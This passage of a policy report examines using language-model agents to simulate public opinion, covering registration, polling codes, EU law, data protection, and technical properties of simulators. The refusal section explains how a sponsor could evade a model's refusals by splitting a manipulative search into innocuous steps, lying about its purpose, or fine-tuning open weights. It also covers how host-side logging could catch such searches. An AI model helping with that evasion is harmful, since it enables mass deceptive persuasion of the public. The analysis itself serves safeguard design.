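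### Registering the design in advance

Cummins recommends that researchers define the purpose of the simulation, the human data they will compare it with and the measure of success before they generate any answers, and ideally register all three. They should also list the plausible versions of the simulation in advance and report the results of all of them, as a specification curve. The city in the example would then have to disclose that about 73 percent of its versions showed no majority.

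If researchers need to pick a single version, Cummins advises them to choose it using one part of the human data and test it on the rest. When he tried this with 85 people, the best version for one half gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 in the human data. In the other half, the same version gave −0.02, compared with 0.357. The method worked much better on the Argyle data, which had 500 people and where the score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A sponsor therefore needs a fairly large human sample to choose a version reliably, which reduces the savings from using agents.

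Registration protects less here than in experiments on people, because a sponsor can run twenty simulations in an afternoon without any outsider noticing, then register the most favorable one as if it were the original plan. A researcher who secretly ran twenty surveys would have to pay for them all, and thousands of respondents would know about them. The validator could make such selection harder by adding its own versions to the list, or by choosing at random which version counts. Vendors could also log every run and give the log to the validator, although a sponsor with its own software could leave runs out.

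### What the polling profession requires

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for pollsters, amended its rules in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) states that answers from digital twins and other synthetic respondents do not come from research participants. Members should not call data created through AI a "poll" or "survey". If they combine agents with people, they must say so clearly and give the number of human responses.

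Members must also name the sponsor and the original source of funding, publish the exact questions and any instructions to chatbots, and describe how they generated the answers. They must explain at which steps researchers validated the AI's output, or state that this information is unknown or unavailable. A member could therefore comply with the code while selling a simulation that nobody has validated.

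The rule about names addresses a real problem. The polling site 50+1 (2026) describes a release that presented its results as a "poll" and disclosed only at the bottom that the respondents were Aaru's agents. A reader who saw only the headline figure would have assumed that people had answered.

ESOMAR, an international association for the research industry, publishes a code with the International Chamber of Commerce. The current version, ICC/ESOMAR (2025), requires researchers to tell clients when they use synthetic data or synthetic personas and how much human oversight there was. Researchers and clients must tell the public when such data played a significant role in published findings. Clients may arrange independent checks of how the researcher collected and prepared the data. Both are also responsible for avoiding "undue selectivity" in published results, which should rule out reporting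 only one favourable version out of a hundred.

Neither code creates the public record that Luo and colleagues want. If a ministry commissions a simulation and never publishes it, the researcher has to explain the method to the ministry but doesn't have to disclose anything to the public. Both associations can investigate complaints, but their codes bind only their own members and the members of other bodies that adopt the codes, so a software company that sells simulated voters might not be bound by either.

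### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they otherwise would not have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has been in force since 2 February 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

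A chatbot that deceives people into giving up their savings would fit this description well, but a simulation that helps a city choose a false leaflet about crime fits less well, because the AI system only ranks the leaflets and people print and deliver them. A prosecutor would also have to show that supporting a congestion charge because of the leaflet causes someone significant harm.

The Act also permits high-risk systems if they meet requirements on accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight. This category includes systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people are "not directly exposed" to, such as tools for organising a campaign. Usually only campaign staff see the output of simulated voters, so this exemption could cover many such simulations.

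In May 2026 the Commission published its interpretation, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026). None of its election examples is a simulated electorate, but several are similar.

| Intended use of the system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Targeting and delivering political advertisements | Yes |
| Talking to voters to win support for a candidate or policy | Yes |
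| Drafting slogans that a party reviews and delivers | No |
| Selecting topics for a campaign to focus on | No |
| Modelling electoral behaviour for academic research | No |

A simulation that ranks slogans for a party's staff most closely resembles the drafting tool, so the rules would probably not cover it. But the draft treats linked AI systems as one when they serve a high-risk purpose together, so the rules would probably cover a simulator that automatically passed its winning message to an advertising system.

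The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network that promotes democracy, wants a stricter rule. EPD's *Intentionality Unlocked* argues that software for analysing voters should be classed as high-risk whenever its results feed directly into attempts to influence those voters. That rule would cover many simulated electorates, because a campaign usually tests messages to send the best one. It would not cover an ordinary government campaign for a congestion charge unless residents were going to vote on the charge.

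The high-risk rules don't yet apply, even to systems that plainly belong in the category. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight as one reason for the changes. EPD expects the Commission to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026.

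### Personal data and consent to a digital twin

Data protection law already applies, and it is strictest where a simulation represents an identifiable person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences or behaviour, which is what a digital twin does. If the data reveals political opinions, the builder needs the person's explicit consent or must meet another of the law's exceptions. Removing the name may not be enough, because a two-hour life story can still identify the person who told it.

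An agent built from a census category, such as suburban women over 45, usually doesn't represent a specific person, so the GDPR does little to protect the people in that category. The regulation's safeguards for automated decisions don't help either, because they apply to decisions about an individual, such as refusing a loan, and not to a congestion charge that a city adopts after testing it on a thousand agents.

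Companies with large archives of old surveys have an incentive to turn them into agents. Under the GDPR, companies can reuse data more easily for scientific research than for other new purposes, if they have suitable safeguards. In June 2026 two industry bodies, EFAMRO and ESOMAR (2026), asked European regulators for more examples of commercial studies that qualify as scientific research, including long-running studies of public policy trends. If regulators agreed, vendors might argue that building twins from old survey answers qualifies too. The ICC/ESOMAR code is more cautious. It requires any new use to fit the original purpose, and it requires researchers to respect a person's request not to use their data for anything else.

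Consent should name the uses, as it did in the Stanford interview study. Someone might be happy for their twin to answer questions about bus timetables but not to help a party write attack advertisements. The ICC/ESOMAR code requires separate consent for "non-research activity", but defines such activity as direct action to change the attitudes or behaviour of the person whose data the researcher used. If a campaign tests a message on one woman's twin and sends it only to her neighbours, the definition doesn't seem to apply.

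How easily people can withdraw their data depends on how the agent was built. Deleting an interview transcript removes the Stanford agent built from it. When developers fine-tune a model on millions of survey answers, as Kolluri and colleagues did, they can't easily remove one person's influence without retraining it. The ICC/ESOMAR code requires deletion only where it is feasible and doesn't compromise earlier results.

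Even a perfect system of individual consent would not fully protect people who refuse to have a twin, because a model could still predict their answers from those of similar people who agreed. Luo and colleagues' demand for collective participation addresses this problem, but it is the hardest of their conditions to meet in a national simulation.

### Sponsors who ignore the rules

Luo and colleagues expect policymakers to adopt simulations slowly and think voluntary rules can work while the field is small. They also argue that setting limits early is in responsible developers' own interest, because one conspicuous failure could turn the public against simulations. They cite the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, after which opposition to nuclear power rose and public support took more than forty years to recover.

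This reasoning applies to developers who care about their reputation, but much less to a state that runs fake accounts or a campaign that never intends to admit using simulated voters. The rules could also put honest agencies at a disadvantage. A health agency that spends months consulting communities before simulating their reactions to a rumour may be too late to rebut it, while the person spreading the rumour can test a new version every hour. An emergency procedure with a review afterwards would reduce this problem, though agencies might be tempted to use it for everything.

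Voluntary rules can still expose some bad behaviour. If most public bodies publish deployment reports, journalists and opposition parties can ask why a particular ministry has none. Governments can also write the rules into contracts, so that a vendor must accept independent validation before a ministry pays. Neither measure applies to a sponsor that builds its own system in secret. The AI Act doesn't always cover such a sponsor either, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

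Rules about the messages themselves are more likely to reach such a sponsor, since a message has to appear in public to have any effect. The Commission's draft points to separate EU laws on political advertising and online platforms for dealing with election interference. These laws can apply to a deceptive advertisement whether its author tested it on agents, on people or not at all. But investigators would see only the finished message, not the thousands of alternatives that the sponsor tried. The company that hosts the language model may be the only outsider able to see those alternatives, and a sponsor can avoid that scrutiny by running an open model on its own computers.

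## Properties the model itself would need

A sponsor that runs an open model on its own computers can escape most of the rules proposed for simulations, so some of the protection would have to come from the model itself. A model that the public could rely on would need at least five properties: distributional fidelity, known uncertainty, robustness to irrelevant context, neutrality between sponsors, and refusal of manipulative objectives. Nobody has shown that a current model has all five, and some of them conflict.

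### Distributional fidelity

A model has distributional fidelity if its agents reproduce the spread of real people's answers, both within and between groups. Training a model to be a helpful assistant makes this harder.

A base model learns to continue text that people have written, and its training penalises it for giving a low probability to what someone actually wrote. Suppose 60 percent of residents support the congestion charge, 30 percent are neutral and 10 percent oppose it. The base model does best by giving each answer its real share, because the probabilities q that minimise

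−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

are the real shares p. Developers then train the model further on ratings of its answers. This stage rewards a high average rating,

Σ qᵢ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the rating of answer i. The sum is highest when the model always gives the best-rated answer, even if that answer is only slightly better than the others. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from the base model, so some variety survives.

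Hu and colleagues use this difference to explain why instruction tuning helped on questions where people mostly agree and hurt where they are divided. Across 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the gain reached 40 points where nearly everyone agreed and turned into a loss at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale from 0 (everyone agrees) to 1 (answers are evenly spread). On a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24.

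Assistant training can also shift opinions in one direction. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found that base models came closer to the spread of answers in Pew's surveys, while some models trained on human ratings leaned to the left. More recently, Columbia's DAPLab, which built the Twin-2K-500 digital twins, has described a "blue-shift", in which richer persona descriptions make simulated answers more progressive. But Verasight's Senate forecasts favoured Republicans by 5.7 points, so a sponsor can't correct for the lean by subtracting a standard amount.

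In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) separate two tasks that earlier studies often mixed up. A model can answer as one person at a time, or it can state what percentage of a group would choose each answer. The researchers tested three base models and their assistant versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey, for the whole public and for six groups. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers, in points.

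| Model | Answering as individuals | Stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 26.3 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, assistant | 45.8 | 21.3 |
| Olmo-3 7B, base | 24.8 | 27.8 |
| Olmo-3 7B, assistant | 37.2 | 28.5 |
| Olmo-3 32B, base | 27.4 | 22.3 |
| Olmo-3 32B, assistant | 42.7 | 18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, assistant | | 14.2 |
| Even split | 27.1 | 27.1 |

The assistants were much worse than the base models at playing individuals, though two of the three were better at stating percentages. An assistant can therefore correctly report that the public is divided and still produce agents who nearly all agree. Even the base models hardly beat an even split on this measure, though they clearly beat it on Wasserstein distance, which counts near misses as smaller errors.

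Training also changed the differences between groups, which were about 70 percent of their real size in the base models and about twice their real size in the assistants. This may be another reason why some studies find simulated groups too close together and others find them too far apart. All the base models were fairly small, and developers don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't check whether the pattern holds for the strongest models.

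A simulation needs to reproduce the relationships between answers as well as the totals for each question, as Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. It could get total support for the charge and for more buses right but be wrong about which people support both. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), which simulates beliefs in Covid-19 misinformation, therefore scores the totals, the relationships between answers, and the match with each person. The match with each person is easy to overrate because a model can get a low average error by staying close to typical answers, as models predicting people's personality scores often did in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026). Sen, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Missing the Margins*, reviewed 211 papers and concluded that researchers have an inflated view of how well language models represent different groups.

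The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that collects public views on AI, has designed a standard test, described in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. The model receives a group's demographic profile and the group's real answers to some questions, for example that 70 percent of young urban American women find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable. It must then predict what percentage of the same group chose each option on a different question, such as whether bonds with AI chatbots are acceptable. CIP compares these predictions with the real percentages to find out how accurate a model is, whether extra information about a group improves its predictions, and whether it does equally well for all groups.

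CIP introduced the framework in 2025 and planned to use it more widely in 2026, according to its annual review, *Democracy and AI*. As of early December 2026, CIP doesn't appear to have published any scores, so sponsors can't yet use the framework to choose a model.

The design also has limits. It asks models to state percentages, so an assistant could score well and still make poor agents. It also needs a simple baseline, since a group's answers to related questions already reveal a lot. The human data, which come from CIP's international discussions about AI, Global Dialogues, are thin for small groups. CIP's *Global Representativeness Index* reports 971 to 1,280 participants per round. If 1,000 participants were split equally among 70 countries, each country would have about 14. A percentage based on 14 people has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a model could be exactly right about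 a country and still get a poor score.

### Known uncertainty

A city needs to know how far a forecast of 60 percent support might be from the truth. A model has known uncertainty if its stated ranges are accurate. For example, about 80 percent of its "80 percent ranges" should contain the real figure. Vivalt's models came close to this when they forecast the effects of economic programmes directly. Agents that play residents don't produce such a range. The variation between agents represents differences between people and doesn't account for errors that all the agents share.

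Even a careful error check may not measure how well a simulation matches real people. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, simulated 10 million agents reacting to a fictional chemical attack on a subway. To reduce computation, their software queried the model for some agents and estimated the answers of similar ones, then checked a sample of the estimates by querying the model. This shows how closely the shortcut matches the full simulation but, as Zheng and colleagues make clear, not how closely the simulation matches people.

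To get a margin of error that does concern people, a sponsor has to calibrate the simulation with a real survey. Suppose the agents for the whole city give 60 percent support. The city also surveys 400 residents chosen at random, and 51 percent of them support the charge. The agents for those same 400 residents give 58 percent, which is 7 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the city is

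60 − (58 − 51) = 53 percent.

If there are many agents, nearly all the uncertainty in this figure comes from the 400 people, and it can be larger than the uncertainty of the survey alone. Suppose each agent answers yes or no and matches its resident 70 percent of the time. The standard error of the corrected figure is then 2.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the survey's own 51 percent. The agents would have to match about 75 percent of residents for the two standard errors to be equal.

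The solution is to give the agents less weight. The same estimate can be written as

51 + λ × (60 − 58),

where λ is 1 for the full correction and 0 if the city ignores the agents. The best weight here is about 0.4. It gives an estimate of 51.8 percent with a standard error of 2.3 points, as if the city had surveyed about 480 people. With the best weight, the agents reduce the variance of the estimate by the square of the correlation between their answers and the residents'. In this example the correlation is 0.4, so the reduction is 16 percent. With the correlation of 0.20 that the Columbia twins achieved, it would be only 4 percent.

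Real tests have produced gains of about that size. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* used 100 human answers to correct simulations of three survey questions. For every method and question, the full correction was less precise than the 100 answers alone. With the best weights, which averaged between 0.05 and 0.3 across questions, the simulation added the equivalent of at most 14 people, and usually far fewer. Bias fell sharply, mainly because such low weights keep the result close to the human survey. A correction for the whole population can also make estimates for a group less accurate. In a survey of what people eat, it increased the error for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent, though it reduced the error for the six other groups tested.

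Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that simulated answers reduced the mean squared error by 3.6 percent on the Columbia data and 1.5 percent on a large election survey. The best weight for the simulated answers was zero for 26 of the 68 Columbia questions and 40 of the 133 election questions. They reduced the error further by using old surveys to predict which questions the agents would answer badly, and putting those questions to more people. The number of people asked each question should be proportional to the square root of the variance that remains after the correction. If that variance is 0.25 for one question and 0.09 for another, the city should divide its interviews between them in the ratio 5 to 3. With this change, the total reduction rose to 11.4 percent on the Columbia data and 10.5 percent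 on the election survey, which would save about one interview in ten.

There is no standard number of people to survey. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) gives no minimum and recommends that sponsors check the errors on held-out data for their own design.

### Robustness to irrelevant context

A simulated resident's view of the congestion charge shouldn't depend on details that have nothing to do with it. Researchers can test this by changing such a detail, rerunning the simulation, and recording both the change in the total and the share of agents that switch. The test should also include changes that ought to matter, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would pass. Many models would fail even when the only change is the order of the facts in a persona.

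In a June 2026 audit, *Revising Context, Shifting Simulated Stance*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues looked at conversations instead of personas. They collected 1,821 Reddit conversations about the Claude, DeepSeek and Llama model families and had a model predict whether a user would end up positive, neutral or negative about the AI. Another model then rewrote the last message the user had received, and the first model predicted again. The table shows the average change for GPT-5.2, on a scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

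| Change to the last message | Average change in stance |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −0.007 |
| Explanation of the user's concerns | +0.031 |
| New arguments in favour | +0.080 |
| Replacement with a meme | +0.088 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the last two changes as increases of 45 and 49 percent, but these percentages are relative to an average starting stance of only 0.179. The 45 percent increase is a change of 0.080, or 4 percent of the length of the scale.

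Only the paraphrase is clearly irrelevant to a user's stance. A real user might be persuaded by a new argument, and the prompt told the model to consider how the discussion could influence the user. Paraphrasing's near-zero average effect is encouraging, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. When the researchers generated the paraphrases again with other settings, 7 to 8 percent of the predicted stances differed. That may not matter much in an opinion poll, but in a simulation where agents respond to one another, each changed stance can affect what happens next.

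The simulators also disagreed about relevant changes. In the conversations about Claude, the added explanations raised the average predicted stance by 0.205 with Qwen3.5-Plus and lowered it by 0.004 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A city testing whether a clearer leaflet would help could get either answer, depending on which model it used. The audit has no data on how real users would have reacted to the rewritten messages, so we can't tell from it which model was more accurate.

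### Neutrality between sponsors

A neutral model gives the same result whoever the client is. To test this, researchers can run one simulation three times, telling the model first that the client is a city hoping to introduce the charge, then that it is a drivers' group hoping to stop it, and then nothing about the client. If simulated support for the charge is 54 percent in the first run and 46 percent in the second, the model has shifted its results by 8 points in the direction its clients want. This differs from a political lean, which would stay the same in all three runs.

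There seems to be little published evidence on whether simulated populations lean toward the sponsor's views. There is good reason to expect that they do, since developers train assistants on ratings from users, who may prefer answers that agree with them. A sponsor can reduce the risk by leaving its name and aims out of the prompt, but the wording of a question may still reveal its aims, as in "Would you support cleaner air for our children through a fair charge?" An outsider could write the question instead.

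The model's maker may also have an interest in the result. For example, a ministry might simulate public reaction to a new AI law using a model from a company the law would regulate. Zhang and colleagues' audit allows a rough check for this kind of bias, because one of the simulators, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted opinions about its maker's products. The table shows the average stance each simulator predicted before any rewriting.

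| Simulator | About Claude | About DeepSeek | About Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.234 | 0.170 | 0.133 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.339 | 0.249 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0.186 | 0.154 | 0.163 |

Of the models, Sonnet predicted the warmest feelings towards Claude, but also towards the other two chatbots. Its figure for Claude is 0.08 above its average for the other two, the same gap as GPT-5.2's, so these results don't suggest that Sonnet favours its maker. This is weak evidence because it covers only one maker's model, and because opinions about a chatbot matter less to a company than opinions about a law that could cost it money.

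A model could pass every test of neutrality and still be badly wrong if its errors were the same for everyone. It would also be as useful to a dishonest sponsor as to an honest one.

### Refusal of manipulative objectives

The model would need to refuse to help a sponsor find the false claim that most frightens older residents, but still help a health agency find out which rumour to rebut first. A test would use pairs of requests that need the same work for opposite purposes, and count both the harmful requests the model accepts and the legitimate ones it refuses. The test should also split some harmful projects into small, innocent-looking steps.

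Those steps are the main difficulty, because a model can judge only the text it is given. In a typical search, each request contains one persona, one leaflet and a question about support. Separate software compares the leaflets. The request doesn't have to mention that the model is scoring one of 10,000 leaflets, that the sponsor will send out the winner, or that the leaflet's claim is false. A sponsor can also lie about its purpose.

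In their audit, Zhang and colleagues had models write messages designed to change a particular user's mind. They told the models to be accurate and avoid manipulation in the text messages, but for the memes they asked only for an argument that would change the user's stance. Their purpose was legitimate, but a campaign could give models the same instructions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to persuade people or fabricate public opinion.

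The company that hosts a model has access to more information than the model does. It can notice that one account has sent thousands of versions of a message about crime and block the account, much as OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's election material.

Downloadable weights remove most of this protection. The weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone who has them can train the model further to comply with requests it would have refused. No company sees the requests or can withdraw the model. Some of the best simulation tools are downloadable models. The base models that Grief-Albert and colleagues found better at playing individuals have had no assistant training, so they have not learned to refuse.

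However, open weights have advantages for honest users. Researchers can inspect the model, and a city can repeat a simulation a year later with the same version. The developer of a hosted model may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

### Where the properties conflict

A faithful simulation has to include residents who oppose the congestion charge because they believe a conspiracy theory about it or dislike the people who live in the centre. Developers train assistants not to spread false claims or express prejudice, so an agent playing such a resident may refuse, or politely object to the cost instead. If 15 percent of residents hold these views and two thirds of their agents soften them, the simulation will show only 5 percent, and the city may be unprepared for the anger at its first public meeting.

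An assistant can avoid part of this conflict by stating percentages. It can estimate that 15 percent of residents believe a conspiracy theory without arguing for the theory. But a city that wants to rehearse the meeting needs agents that speak as those residents would, and a model that does this convincingly could also write propaganda for them.

Misuse creates a deeper conflict, because greater fidelity helps a search for dishonest messages as much as a search for honest ones. The other technical properties also help both. A manipulator can use a known margin of error to decide how many messages to test on people, and robustness keeps the search from selecting messages for quirks of wording. Refusal is the only property that depends on whether the purpose is good or bad, and it is also the easiest for a user with the weights to remove.

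Poor fidelity isn't a good safeguard, though, because a dishonest sponsor can still test a shortlist on real people. The practical choice is who can use an accurate simulator and what they can get from it.

### Separate models, restricted access and aggregate-only output

Developers could train simulators on a wide range of human answers and keep them separate from assistants, which would retain their politeness and refusals. Early examples are the Socrates models, which Kolluri and colleagues trained on past experiments, and Centaur, a Llama base model further trained on a large collection of psychology experiments. In Hu and colleagues' benchmark, Centaur scored 8.5 out of 100, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Both improved on the base model, but Centaur did so by keeping the variety of answers needed for questions on which people disagree. A separate simulator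 plausibly has an advantage on those questions, but it isn't yet the better choice overall. It also makes misuse easier if its developer trains it to play anyone, gives it no refusals and publishes the weights.

Restricted access deals with that problem more directly. A statistics office or a company could host the simulator, approve each project, and log every run. Many statistics offices already give approved researchers access to confidential records in a similar way. The host could use the log to detect a search that isn't visible in any single request. It could also limit the number of messages each project tests. In the earlier leaflet example, the best of 100 leaflets, chosen with a perfectly accurate simulator, had a real effect of 3.5 points. With a limit of five leaflets, the best would average about 2.2 points. The limit would weaken honest and manipulative campaigns by the same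 amount.

Whoever hosts the simulator would gain power. *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that systems that model people's thinking can become "infrastructures through which cognition is represented, simulated, classified". A government that controlled the only good simulator of its citizens could deny the opposition access and approve its own projects. An independent host that published its reasons for each decision would reduce this danger.

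A host could go further and release only totals for large groups, without transcripts or individual answers. This protects people whose digital twins are in the system if the host also blocks comparisons designed to single someone out. Suppose 600 of 1,000 twins support the charge. If a user removes one woman from the group and the figure falls from 60 percent to 59.96, the user learns that her twin supported it. Rounding to whole percentages would hide the change. Releasing only totals also suits current assistants, which are better at stating percentages than at playing individuals.

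Reporting only rounded totals does much less to prevent mass persuasion. A sponsor can still use totals to choose the most effective leaflet, although rounding makes it harder to separate leaflets with similar effects. In some projects it also removes the most useful detail, because totals don't show what to fix. GovTech's officers need to read a persona's objection to a poster, and the emergency planners found the missing ramp by watching individual agents cross the stadium.

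The right restriction therefore depends on the task. When a poll could answer the question, users need only totals, preferably corrected with a human sample. For a rehearsal or a search for objections, they need to see individual agents, so approval and logging matter more. These controls work only while the hosted simulator is clearly better than one a sponsor can build from an open base model and old survey answers.
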